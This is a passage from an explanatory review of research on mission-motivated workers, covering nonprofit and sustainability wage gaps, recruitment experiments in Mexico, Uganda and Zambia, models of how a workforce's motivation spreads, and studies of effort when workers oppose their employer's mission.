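Johnston and Johnston (2020), in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move*, found that about four-fifths of the nonprofit pay gap in Florida came from differences between the people who worked in each sector. They used tax records from 2003 to 2012 to follow more than 150,000 moves between for-profit and nonprofit employers, with at least 18 months in the job before and after each move. To allow for the usual effects of changing jobs, they compared these moves with moves between employers of the same kind. The average nonprofit worker earned 5.5% less than the average for-profit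 worker, but the same worker earned only about 1% less at a nonprofit.

The 1% average combines very different employers. The same worker earned 13% less in legal aid and 10% less at a religious body, but no less at a hospital and 5% more at a nonprofit childcare center. This is roughly what we would expect if workers were donating labor, since a nonprofit hospital may seem little different from a for-profit one to its staff. Many staff don't know which kind they work for. In Florida, 72% of hospital workers were at nonprofits, but only 43% said so in a census survey. Yet Johnston and Johnston found no correlation between how often an industry's workers got this wrong and the size of its pay penalty.

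Workers at the 95th percentile of earnings took a 10% pay cut at a nonprofit, while the lowest earners gained about 3%. High earners may accept less because they get more say over the organization's direction. Another possible explanation is tax law. The IRS can make an overpaid nonprofit manager return the excess and pay a 25% tax on it, and can fine the board members who approved it.

In 2005 a given worker earned 6.5% less at a nonprofit. By 2008 the gap had disappeared, and from 2009 to 2012 nonprofits paid 2 to 3% more. Workers' taste for good causes is very unlikely to have changed enough in four years to explain this. Johnston and Johnston suggest that nonprofits drew on savings to keep up wages during the recession. The records also don't include hours worked, so a worker who took a shorter week at a charity would appear to have accepted lower pay.

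Jones (2015), in *The supply and demand of motivated labor*, proposed that the pay gap appears in some cases and not others because the last person hired sets the wage. A nonprofit sector would therefore pay less only while it can fill its jobs with people who care about the cause. Jones found the largest pay penalties in areas where nonprofits needed only a small share of the labor force. Johnston and Johnston looked for the same pattern across industries and did not find it, but Jones's comparison of areas is probably the better test because industries differ in many other ways.

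Competition for motivated workers has a similar effect. *Thanks for Nothing* (2009), by Ghatak and Hannes Mueller, argues that nonprofits exist partly because motivated workers are in excess supply, which lets managers keep the benefit of the workers' low pay. If employers had to compete for them, the workers would keep more of that benefit.

Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor* (2025) reports that many nonprofit chief executives who stayed in the same job took pay cuts when states raised the minimum wage and labor costs rose. The cuts were larger among those the researchers expected to believe more firmly in the cause. Such a cut is closer to a donation than a wage gap is, because the executive gave up pay they had been receiving. But a board short of money may also have imposed the cut on an executive who had no better job to go to.

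### Experiments that record the wage people ask for

Researchers can separate the effect of an employer's message from differences in workers' ability by choosing at random who sees it. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, did this in two online labor markets. She advertised short jobs, told some workers about the employer's socially responsible activities, and asked all of them what payment they would accept. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

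The first employer was a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tasks of a few minutes for pay that rarely exceeds a dollar. Workers who read about its good works asked for about 12% less on average, an effect Burbano calls marginal. The best performers responded more strongly, giving up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. The second employer was a real start-up on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars. There, the message about good works lowered bids by 44%.

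The second figure is not a forecast of what people would accept for a career. Giving up 44% of a small contract is a very different sacrifice from giving up 44% of a salary, and a freelancer who bids low also improves her chance of winning the job. The employers were also ordinary for-profit businesses, so the message described their conduct, not their purpose. In a survey after the first experiment, Burbano found signs that workers took the message as evidence that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. That would lead even a worker with no interest in the good works to accept less.

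*Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) reviews several related experiments. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List advertised data-collection jobs with and without a social mission of helping underprivileged children. In the 2016 version of their study, the mission increased the number of interested candidates by 26%. It also attracted people who were more productive, did better work and chose longer hours. The experiment measured applications and performance, not the lowest wage people would accept, so it gives no pay discount to compare with Burbano's. It shows that a mission can give an employer more applicants to choose from without raising pay.

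Another study in the review followed management consultants who could spend time on nonprofit projects. Those who did accepted lower pay during the projects and were afterwards about 30% less likely to leave the firm. The projects involved the same tasks as their commercial work but for a different beneficiary, which is close to the situation the theory describes. However, the consultants who took part may have differed from those who didn't.

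### The Swedish sustainability wage gap

Experiments with small payments don't show whether people make the same trade with their main income. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, tested this with records of the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They surveyed 300 people online to get ratings of how environmentally sustainable 95 industries were, then compared pay in the top-rated fifth of industries with pay in the rest. Their main results are for men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests supplied measures of men's cognitive and other skills.

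Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation and year in other industries. The gap was about 13% in generic occupations, which exist in almost every industry. These occupations allow a closer comparison because an accountant does much the same work for a railway as for a mine. When workers moved between the two kinds of industry, their pay differed by about 5%.

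Unlike the drop in Florida, the drop from 8 to 5% was not due to unobserved ability. Krueger and colleagues ran the original comparison, without fixed effects, on only the workers who had switched, and again found a gap of about 5%. Switchers had a smaller gap than workers who had stayed in one kind of industry throughout, for whom it was about 10%. People who care most about an employer's purpose may be the least likely to work anywhere else. If so, studies of job changers, including the Florida one, miss the workers with the strongest attachment. But nobody can run the same check on people who never move, so some of their larger gap could still come from ability.

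Krueger and colleagues also tested other explanations for the pay gap. Faster raises did not make up for lower starting pay, since the gap remained after more than ten years with an employer. Workers in sustainable industries did not work shorter hours. Within an industry, firms with the highest environmental ratings paid about 4% less than others, and pay was higher in years when bad news damaged a firm's reputation. The last two results weaken the objection that polluting industries pay more because they are more profitable and share the profits with their staff.

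The ratings are the weakest part of the study. Half of the raters were 24 or younger, most may have known nothing about Sweden, and they answered in 2021, four years after the wage data end. Their views are only a rough guide to how Swedish workers saw an industry in, say, 2003. But official emissions figures gave a similar wage gap of 6 to 7%. Krueger and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026, in Switzerland and Brazil, in which workers gave up pay to work for more sustainable or responsible employers.

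### Why lower pay does not prove devotion

A pleasant job and the benefit a worker gets from the mission, θ, both lower the pay she will accept. Only θ makes her work harder, because its value to her depends on the project succeeding, while a pleasant job is worth the same to her either way.

In the earlier school example, where the teachers' outside option is 0.125, a teacher who cares only about money needs a bonus of 0.5 to take the job. A teacher with a θ of 0.2 will take it for 0.3. So will a teacher with a θ of zero who likes the short commute and the garden, if she values them at 0.08. The school can't tell these last two apart when it makes its offers, because they accept the same bonus, but over the year the teacher with a θ of 0.2 gives effort of 0.5 and the other gives only 0.3.

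Evidence on performance is therefore more informative than evidence on pay alone. Jones found that nonprofits did higher-quality work than for-profits in the areas with the largest pay penalties, and Hedblom and his colleagues found that a social mission attracted better workers. Mission motivation (θ) explains both results better than an ordinary perk such as a pleasant commute would. Neither result is conclusive, because able people might also have more freedom to choose their employers.

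People will accept lower pay for work that feels purposeful even when it serves no mission. In an experiment that Cassar and Meier describe, participants wanted 40% more pay to assemble Lego figures when they knew the figures would be destroyed than when the figures were kept intact. Cassar and Meier also cite evidence that people accept low returns from self-employment because they like being their own boss, and that recognition for good work raises effort.

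More ordinary advantages, such as training, can also make up for lower pay. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found that nonprofits in California paid lower wages than for-profits, especially for skilled work, but more often provided training and benefits. A young lawyer who takes a low salary at a nonprofit in exchange for good training may be making a sound financial decision. The nonprofits also used less incentive pay. Besley and Ghatak would predict this of employers with motivated staff, but it would also happen if the work were hard to measure.

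A high salary also does not show that a person is indifferent to good causes. Morduch and Szafarz (2019) point out in *Altruism and Occupational Choice* that some altruists choose a better-paid job so that they can give more away. These people may, however, have no attachment to their employer's own mission.

These motives affect which changes leaders can make without taking away an employee's reason for accepting lower pay. Suppose three biologists each took a $20,000 pay cut to join a company that works mainly on malaria, lets them publish and gives them freedom in their research. The first wants publications for her next job, the second likes choosing her own experiments, and the third wants fewer people to die of malaria. If the company switches to hair loss but keeps the same publishing rules and research freedom, only the third loses her reason for taking the pay cut.

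## Whether higher pay drives out mission-minded applicants: Mexico, Uganda and Zambia

An employer that pays below the market mostly attracts people who care about its mission or like the job for some other reason. If it raises pay, other people have a reason to apply too. Several economists have therefore warned that higher pay could fill public agencies and charities with less devoted staff. Field experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia tested this by changing what people learned about pay or promotion before they applied, and the results differed.

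### When able applicants are also public-spirited

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of its most deprived municipalities. The agents would find out which public services were missing and work with the authorities to provide them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive to test the effect of pay. The government advertised the job at 106 sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. In all, 2,254 people applied and took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

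The higher wage attracted 26% more applicants, and they were more able. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from a research network that runs randomized trials, they had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and 0.09 higher on motivation for public service. The difference in motivation is small, about enough to move someone from the median to the 54th percentile, but the warnings had been that higher pay would attract less motivated applicants.

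Dal Bó and his colleagues explain this with a model in which people apply if the wage plus the value they put on public service is at least what they expect to earn elsewhere. The effect of a raise depends on whether public-spirited people also have better-paid alternatives. The figures below are illustrative and in pesos a month.

| | Pay elsewhere | Value of public service | Lowest acceptable wage |
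|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability and public spirit unrelated** | | | |
| Ana | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Bruno | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Carla | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Diego | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| **Ability and public spirit related** | | | |
| Elena | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Felipe | 5,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Gloria | 7,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

In the first group, only Ana applies at a wage of 4,000. At 5,000 Bruno and Carla also apply, and the applicants' average value for public service falls from 1,000 to 667. In the second group, only Elena, who places no value on public service, applies at 4,000. At 5,000 Felipe also applies, and the average rises from 0 to 250. The applicants' average ability, measured by what they could earn elsewhere, rises in both groups.

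The second result holds only if pay elsewhere rises by more than a peso for each extra peso of public spirit. If Gloria could earn only 4,500 elsewhere, she would work for 3,500 and would be the first to apply. The Mexican results suggest that, among the people the advertisements reached, earning power rose with public spirit fast enough to meet this condition.

The evidence on motivation comes from questionnaires that people filled in while applying for a government job, so they had a reason to give public-spirited answers, and abler applicants may have been better at giving them. The researchers did not follow the agents to see how well they worked. Their model treats public spirit as a benefit of holding the post, like a short commute, rather than a stake in the success of the work (θ), so it doesn't predict effort.

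Higher pay also increased the share of people who accepted a job offer, from 43% at the lower wage to 58% at the higher one. Each extra ten kilometers between home and work reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage and had almost no effect at the higher one. So the lower wage selected for people who lived nearby as well as for devotion.

### What a high salary suggests about the job

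In Uganda, higher advertised pay discouraged some of the people the employer most wanted to hire. BRAC, one of the world's largest nongovernmental organizations, recruits village women as part-time community health promoters. The promoters visit households, teach people about health and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They also sell soap, painkillers and household goods at a small profit, and their earnings vary widely.

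Earnings vary so much that Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, could advertise the same job with very different figures. Some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), some that they could earn up to 30,000 ($9), and some that they would earn at least 7,000 ($2). She randomly assigned the figures across 315 new microfinance groups, the village savings and loan groups from which BRAC recruits.

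She first asked 6,845 women what they thought of the job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 40% of the comparison group thought it was more about private gain than about the community's health, compared with 47% of the women who saw the highest earnings figure.

In a separate experiment, 4,863 other women could apply. The BRAC institute's summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that higher pay attracted 36% more applicants. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised pay was high, while those who had never volunteered were more likely to. Among the promoters BRAC hired, those who had seen the highest pay figure carried out fewer checks on mothers, and about 33% of them quit within two years, compared with about 19% of those who had seen the lowest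 figure.

A worker's θ depends on what she thinks the employer is doing. Suppose a woman would give up 30,000 shillings a month to improve health in her village but would give up nothing to sell soap. If she takes an extra 20,000 shillings of pay as a sign that the job is mainly about selling soap, the offer is worth 10,000 shillings less to her than before. This cannot happen in Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model, because workers already know each employer's mission.

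Some of the women may have quit because they were disappointed with their earnings, since few promoters earn anything like 200,000 shillings. But disappointment cannot explain why former volunteers were less likely to apply. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to present the job more as volunteering and to say less about the money.

Uganda's result probably differs from Mexico's because people in Uganda inferred more about the work from the pay offer. The two Mexican wages differed by a third, and both were close to the 4,276 pesos that applicants had earned on average in their last jobs. Neither would have seemed strange for a full-time government post. In Uganda, the highest pay figure was more than 28 times the lowest, and the women knew little else about the job. People who already know an organization well should infer less about its purpose from its pay.

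### Choosing among the applicants

In Zambia, the government created a new post, the community health assistant, and placed two assistants in each community. This increased the health staff of an average community by 133%, according to *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, a 2015 working paper on an experiment in how the assistants were recruited. In some districts, the recruitment materials emphasized service to the community, which made the post look like familiar informal roles such as village health worker or traditional birth attendant. In the others, they emphasized the chance of a career in the health ministry. The job was the same everywhere, so later differences in performance came from who applied and whom the government hired.

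Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee published the final results in 2020. Applicants who responded to the career message were less public-spirited on average, but only because of the less able ones, who were unlikely to get the job. The extra applicants at the top of the ability range were more talented than those who responded to the community message, and just as public-spirited. Local panels hired them, and they made 29% more household visits than workers recruited with the community message. Child malnutrition in their areas was also 25% lower.

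So a message can worsen the pool of applicants and still improve the staff, if the employer can choose among them. BRAC's officers in Uganda also interviewed applicants, but they had only two or three for each place and could not select former volunteers who didn't apply. The career message also differed from a promise of high earnings, because a career in the health ministry appeals to people who want to work in health, while high earnings from selling soap do not.

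The Mexican government screened applicants only by an IQ threshold, then drew names at random from the 1,875 who remained, taking account of where they lived. Public-spirited applicants had no advantage at that stage.

Employers who can see both ability and generosity may still choose ability. In Leal's hiring experiment, workers could solve a sum, which earned them and their manager 10 points each, or skip it and earn 15 points while the manager got nothing. Managers could therefore earn more from workers who were generous as well as quick, but they gave a correct sum on an earlier test about three times the weight of a token shared with a stranger. Managers from science, engineering and health faculties gave a sum just over eight times the weight of a token.

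The managers disagreed most about the candidate who had solved all ten sums and shared no tokens. Of the 78 managers whose answers Leal analyzed, 21 ranked this candidate in the top three and 22 in the bottom five. Managers who had given away more tokens than they had solved sums put more weight on generosity, valuing each token shared at 3.65 points and each sum solved at 2.10. Founders who care about a mission may therefore hire people who also care about it, and may get fewer such people when they hand over hiring to managers who care less.

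Real employers also have less reliable information than Leal's managers had. Nobody told the workers that managers would judge them on the tokens they gave away, so they had no reason to give more to impress them. A job applicant knows that enthusiasm for the mission helps and may exaggerate it. A record of unpaid work or accepting a pay cut is harder to fake, although people also accept low pay for other reasons, as the Mexican commuters show. Ghatak's list of open questions in the field includes how to select for both ability and motivation when the employer can observe neither.

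Recruitment may also matter less than how workers are monitored and rewarded once hired. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* reports that, in a later experiment with agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone, changes to recruitment made little difference, but community monitoring and financial incentives had an effect.

### How a workforce keeps or loses its motivation

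People who join without much interest in a mission can acquire it from colleagues. Besley and Ghatak (2023), in *The Evolution of Motivation*, model a company whose owner cares only about profit and whose staff are either motivated or selfish. A mission costs the company money, for example by requiring cleaner but more expensive technology. In return, the motivated staff work harder. The company cannot tell the two types apart, so it offers everyone the same bonus.

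Whether keeping the mission raises profit depends on μ, the share of staff who are motivated. Suppose each worker's success is worth 0.6 to the company. Motivated workers also value their own success at 0.3, but only if the company keeps the mission. Each worker succeeds if they make an effort, and the cost of effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the mission costs 0.04 per worker. With the most profitable bonus in each case, profit per worker is (0.6 + 0.3μ)²/4 − 0.04 with the mission and 0.09 without it.

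| Motivated share | Bonus with mission | Profit with mission | Profit without mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.163 | 0.090 |

In this example, if more than about 40% of staff care about the mission, even an owner with no interest in it keeps it, because the effort lost by dropping it would outweigh the savings. Besley and Ghatak call this a kind of "soft power" that workers have over the company's objective. Below that threshold, the owner gains by dropping the mission. A more profitable company can keep a mission with a smaller share of motivated staff. If success were worth 0.8 to the company instead of 0.6, the threshold would fall to about 31%.

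The share of motivated staff changes as people join. In the basic model every newcomer arrives selfish and gets a mentor at random from the existing staff. Newcomers also compare how well the two types are doing. While the company keeps its mission, motivated staff make an effort more often and so collect more bonuses, which makes their attitude attractive. If the company drops the mission, they like working there slightly less than selfish staff do, make less effort and earn less. The share in the next period is:

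μ + ρμ(1 − μ)(2G − 1)

ρ is the proportion of new staff, and G is the chance that a newcomer with a motivated mentor takes after that mentor directly. G is above one half when motivated staff are doing better and below one half when they are doing worse. The share of motivated staff therefore rises toward 100% if it starts above the threshold and falls toward zero if it starts below.

A hypothetical company has 100 staff, of whom 60 are motivated, and G is 0.8. It doubles its staff each year, so half of them are always new. A newcomer with a motivated mentor becomes motivated 92% of the time, through either the mentor or other colleagues. With a selfish mentor, the figure is 48%. Overall, 74% of newcomers become motivated, which raises the motivated share of staff from 60% to 67% in a year. If the company had replaced only a tenth of its staff instead, the share would have risen to 61%. Fast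 growth in this model speeds up whatever change was already under way, rather than diluting the mission.

That result depends on every newcomer having a mentor. In a company that doubles each year, this means every existing employee trains someone each year. If only 40% of newcomers have a mentor and the others stay as they were when they arrived, the share of recruits who are motivated from the start matters a great deal. The next table gives the motivated share of the whole staff if 0%, 10% or 30% of recruits arrive motivated and remain so.

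| | 0% arrive motivated | 10% arrive motivated | 30% arrive motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After one year | 45% | 48% | 55% |
| After two years | 34% | 41% | 53% |
| After three years | Already below threshold | 35% | 51% |

With no motivated recruits, the company falls below the threshold in the second year, and with 10% it does so in the third. With 30%, the share settles at about 47% and the mission survives. A change in recruitment like the one in Uganda could therefore decide whether a fast-growing company keeps its mission, even if it made little difference to any single year's intake. (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has reportedly worried about his own company's new hires.)

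If a founder cares enough about the mission to keep it at a loss, motivation has time to spread among the staff. Once the share of motivated staff passes the threshold, even a successor who cares only about profit will keep the mission. If the founder leaves before then, that successor will drop it.

Besley and Ghatak's example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company whose two founders had strong views on ethical sourcing. Many people expected Unilever to abandon those principles when it bought the company, but in 2023 Besley and Ghatak judged that it had kept them. Then in September 2025 co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned, saying the company had lost its freedom to speak out on social issues. That dispute was over political campaigning, not sourcing, so an owner may keep the part of a mission that helps the business while suppressing another part.

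In the 2023 model, the owner considers only the current year's profit. Besley, Ghatak and Xu extended it in 2025 to owners who plan ahead. According to Ghatak's summary of their results, a patient owner may accept lower profits for a while to build a motivated workforce, which then effectively locks the company into its mission. An impatient owner may give up too early. A rule forcing such an owner to keep the mission could even raise the company's long-run profits.

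## What happens to effort when worker and mission do not match: campaign workers and US procurement officers

In the models discussed so far, an owner with no interest in a mission may still keep it, because staff would work less hard without it. Studies of pay and recruitment can't show how much effort would fall, since people who dislike an employer's mission seldom apply. Economists have instead measured the drop by randomly assigning people to a cause they oppose, and by following people who stayed in the same job while its mission changed.

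### Students who wrote letters for the wrong candidate

For *Motivating Agents* (2013), Carpenter and Gong, two economists at Middlebury College, paid students to work for the campaigns of Barack Obama and Mitt Romney during the 2012 US presidential election. They first surveyed the students' politics. About two weeks later, they began bringing the 207 students to a laboratory and randomly assigned each to one of the candidates. The students had 15 minutes to address envelopes to independent voters in a contested Ohio county and fill them with letters describing the candidate's platform. All the students earned a base wage of $20, and about half, also chosen at random, earned an additional 50 cents or $1 for each finished letter.

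| Letters finished in 15 minutes | Flat $20 | $20 plus piece rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student favors the candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| Student favors the opponent | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

Across both pay schemes, matched students finished 72% more letters than mismatched ones, mostly because many mismatched students refused to write any. About 41% of the mismatched students on flat pay finished no letters, and even with a piece rate about a quarter finished none. Only one of the 104 matched students finished none. Among students who finished at least one letter, the matched ones produced about 19% more.

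Before the campaign work, all the students spent 15 minutes on unpaid thank-you letters to the college's donors, and both groups averaged about 14 letters. So on flat pay, the matched students worked for their candidate at roughly the same pace as they had for the college, while the mismatched students worked at less than half that pace.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, effort is the bonus plus the worker's motivation (b + θ), so a bonus can replace missing motivation. The piece rate in the experiment largely did this, recovering about two-thirds of the output lost to the mismatch. But the model also implies that a given bonus adds the same amount of effort for every worker, whereas the piece rate added 5.4 letters for mismatched students and only 1.9 for matched ones.

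Carpenter and Gong's own model allows for this. They assume that each further letter for a favored candidate gives a little less satisfaction than the last, and that each further letter for the opponent is a little less galling than the last. Let c be how fast the cost of effort rises and m how fast these feelings fade. An extra dollar of piece rate then raises effort by 1/(c + m) for a matched worker and by 1/(c − m) for a mismatched one. If c is 1 and m is 0.5, the dollar adds 0.67 units of effort from the matched worker and 2 from the mismatched one. Besley and Ghatak's formula is the case in which m is zero. (A duller explanation is that matched students were already writing about as fast as they could.)

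The bonus was much better value for mismatched students. Output hardly differed between the two piece rates, so this comparison uses the lower one, 50 cents a letter. At that rate, a campaign would pay a matched student about $8.30 in bonuses for two extra letters and a mismatched student about $5.90 for more than five. This fits Besley and Ghatak's prediction that employers will offer larger bonuses to workers who don't share the mission.

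In their model, though, the least motivated worker is indifferent, with a θ of zero, and many of these students were hostile. The survey had asked each student to divide $100 between a candidate's campaign and themselves, and Carpenter and Gong carried out the choices of five students picked at random. Students who kept all the money finished 12.8 letters on average, while those who gave some away finished 15.8 for their own candidate and 7.3 for the opponent. Opposition reduced output by more (5.5 letters) than support raised it (3). This comparison is less secure than the main result because generosity was not randomly assigned. If it is right, a new mission that staff actively dislike can push θ below zero and reduce effort by more than the old mission raised it.

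Matched students who had given more to their candidate worked no harder than those who had given less. Among mismatched students, each extra $10 given to the preferred candidate was associated with about half a letter less for the opponent. An employer could not have used the output of matched staff to tell who would resist most if the mission changed.

Small disagreements do not seem to have reduced effort. Carpenter and Gong measured the distance between each student's politics and the candidate's on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Students one point away finished as many letters as those with no gap, while students four points away finished about seven fewer. If the same holds for one person over time, a small change in mission does not reduce staff effort, and staff may react only after several such changes.

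About 85% of the students leaned Democratic, so the mismatched group consisted mostly of Democrats writing letters for Romney. The work lasted 15 minutes, and students could refuse to do it without risking their careers. Few employers have missions as divisive as a presidential campaign. For these reasons, 72% is probably close to the largest effect a mismatch could have.

### Whether the employer has to share the cause

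A campaign wants its candidate to win, but a company can support a cause its owners don't care about, for instance by matching employees' donations to charities of their choice. In *What drives motivated agents*, Koppel and Regner tested whether such support motivates workers as much as support from an employer who shares the cause. They had 108 students play employers and workers. The employer offered a wage between 0 and 50 and could give a tenth of the profit to charity, and the worker then chose how much costly effort to make. In some rounds the donation went to the worker's favorite charity, whatever the employer thought of it. In others it went to the employer's favorite, which was sometimes also the worker's.

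Workers made more effort when the employer had picked the same charity as they had. When the experiment's rules, rather than the employer, sent the money to the worker's chosen charity, effort was no higher than when the money went to a charity the worker hadn't chosen. The effect of a shared cause was small, at most about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, compared with average effort of about three. It also faded as pay rose and was no longer detectable above a wage of about 25, the median offer.

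*Efficiency Wages with Motivated Agents* (Armouti-Hansen, Cassar and colleagues, 2021) used a similar game but got a different result. A donation raised effort by about the same amount at every wage, and which charity received it made little difference. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't settle whether generous pay weakens a mission's effect on effort. In both experiments workers received a fixed wage and could work harder out of gratitude for it, whereas Carpenter and Gong paid a piece rate for each letter.

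### Civil servants after a change of president

American presidents change the government's priorities every four or eight years, but most of the staff stay. Political appointees, whom a president can dismiss at will, hold only about 0.24% of federal positions. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) links the 1997–2019 personnel records of nearly two million federal employees to voter files that record or estimate each person's party.

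The share of Democrats among political appointees was about 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, while among career civil servants the difference was about 0.2 points. Overall departures did not rise noticeably around a change of president, except among the small group of career senior executives, more of whom left in the last quarter of the Obama administration. Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that for most civil servants the benefits of a long government career outweigh a few years under a president they dislike, and that some stay to influence policy from inside.

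To find out whether those who stayed worked less well, the researchers studied procurement officers, who do comparable work with measurable results. These officers select the government's contractors and check on their progress. The data cover about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction that 15,187 officers handled between 2004 and 2019, excluding Department of Defense contracts. The main measure of performance is the cost overrun, the percentage by which a contract's final cost exceeds the original price.

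Republican and Democratic officers may differ in ability, or work in departments with different kinds of contract, so Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer with the same officer under another president. Suppose a Democrat's contracts run 20% over budget under George W. Bush and 18% under Obama, while a Republican's run 17% over under both. The Democrat's overruns have fallen by two percentage points relative to the Republican's. The Democrat gained a president of the same party and the Republican lost one, so each change accounts for half of that difference, and a match reduces overruns by one point. The rest of the Democrat's fall comes from a general improvement of one point that affected both officers and offset the rise in the Republican's overruns from losing a match.

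The actual estimate is close to this. Contracts ran 18.6% over budget on average, and a mismatch between officer and president added about 1.1 points, or 6% of the average overrun. (The researchers estimated 8% in their 2021 working paper.) On a $1 million contract, that is about $11,000 on top of an average overrun of $186,000. The effect was concentrated in contracts of at least $25,000, where it was 1.8 points. The researchers found no clear effect on delays across all contracts, but in those expected to last at least 148 days, a mismatch added 1.7% of the planned duration, which is about three days on a 200-day contract.

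The effect was about the same size in data covering the change from Bush to Obama and in data covering the change from Obama to Trump, so it doesn't depend on one unusual president. The gap between the two groups of officers had not been widening before each change. Mismatched officers did not manage more contracts or harder ones, and the link between performance and promotion was no different for them. Motivation is therefore the most likely explanation.

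A government survey with more than 5.5 million responses from 2006 to 2020 offers some direct support for this. Employees in groups with more Democrats reported more effort, and identified more with their department's mission, when a Democrat was president. The survey is anonymous and doesn't record party, so Spenkuch and colleagues estimated each respondent's politics from sex, minority status and department. Respondents who were likely to share the president's party also reported more trust and better feedback from their supervisors, so part of the effect may come from how managers and staff treated each other.

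The finding also helps to choose between theories of public service. In the model that Dal Bó and his colleagues used for Mexico, public spirit is only a benefit of holding a government post, so a new president should not affect performance. The overruns are easier to explain if officers care about what the government does, as Besley and Ghatak assume.

When a president changes policy, staff who disagree therefore do worse work, but the effect is small. Under the π + θ rule, a leader drops a change only if staff lose more from it than the leader gains, and few presidents would give up a policy they had campaigned on to save 1% on procurement. The extra spending is also very hard to notice, so a president may not know to take it into account. It is spread over thousands of officers whose contracts run over budget for many other reasons, and detecting it took data on more than a million contracts.

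The officers reacted much less than the students for several reasons. A student assigned to the wrong candidate was working directly against their own side, while an officer who buys cleaning services does much the same work under any president. An officer who refused to do that work would also risk their career. And people who enter the civil service know they will serve presidents of both parties, so those who would find this unbearable can choose other work. Employees who joined an organization for a particular mission had no such warning and may react more strongly when it changes. But a private employer can dismiss or reassign them more easily than a president can dismiss or reassign a civil servant. Spenkuch and colleagues leave open whether mismatch does more damage in companies or in government.

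### When a firm with a social mission chooses profit

A change of president is public and expected, but a company's staff may discover what its leaders care about only when the mission conflicts with profit. In *Not Walking the Talk*, Andrassy, Burke and Stern ran an experiment in which a firm's mission statement stressed either environmental and social impact or shareholder value. People at first worked harder for the firm with the social mission. The firm then made a decision that favored either impact or profit.

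People responded well when the firm put impact first, whatever its mission statement said. When it put profit first, they reacted worse if the firm had a social mission than if it had promised only to serve shareholders. Effort did not return to its original level if the firm later reversed its decision. The mission and the firm's decisions also affected whether people intended to leave.

The failure to recover makes more sense if people learned something from the decision about the people in charge. If θ depended only on the current mission, restoring the mission should restore the effort. But if workers are unsure of an owner's sincerity, as in Thakor's model, an owner who has once put profit first will have trouble persuading them again.

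Lasting damage of this kind gives a leader more reason to avoid a change of course, but less reason to reverse one already made. Suppose a change would bring in $1 million a year but lose $1.2 million a year worth of staff effort. A leader who foresees the loss won't make the change. A leader who doesn't foresee it would want to reverse the change if all the effort came back. But if only $500,000 worth came back, reversing would mean giving up $1 million a year to regain half that, so the leader would do better to carry on with staff who work less hard than before.

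### Whether committed staff need less monitoring

If committed workers do the unobserved parts of a job anyway, an employer can save the cost of monitoring them, and monitoring might even do harm. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which a worker held 120 points and decided how many to give to an employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the employer could set a minimum or leave the worker free. A selfish worker gives nothing when free to choose, so on the standard view the employer should always set a minimum.

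When the employer set a minimum of 10 points, workers gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when the employer left them free. They gave about as much with a minimum of 20 as with none. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

Whether control benefits the employer depends on how many workers are selfish and how much effort she can enforce. Suppose selfish workers give as little as they can, while the others give 30 if the employer trusts them. If she sets a minimum instead, the others give 15 or the minimum, whichever is higher.

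| Share of selfish workers | Average with no minimum | Average with a minimum of 10 | Average with a minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 6 | 11 | 20 |

In this example, the employer should set no minimum if fewer than a third of the workers are selfish, and otherwise impose the minimum of 20. If the employer can enforce either minimum, 10 is never the best choice, because it offends the willing workers and gets little out of the selfish ones. If the employer can enforce only the minimum of 10, it should set no minimum unless more than 60% of the workers are selfish.

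Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that the share of people who react badly to control differs between laboratories in different countries, and that the evidence is mixed on whether the lost motivation outweighs the benefits of control. They suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people respond. Falk and Kosfeld's game also had no mission. The workers who gave points freely did so out of goodwill toward the employer, and a worker devoted to a cause might not mind a check that protects it. For example, a nurse who cares about her patients may welcome an audit of infection rates.

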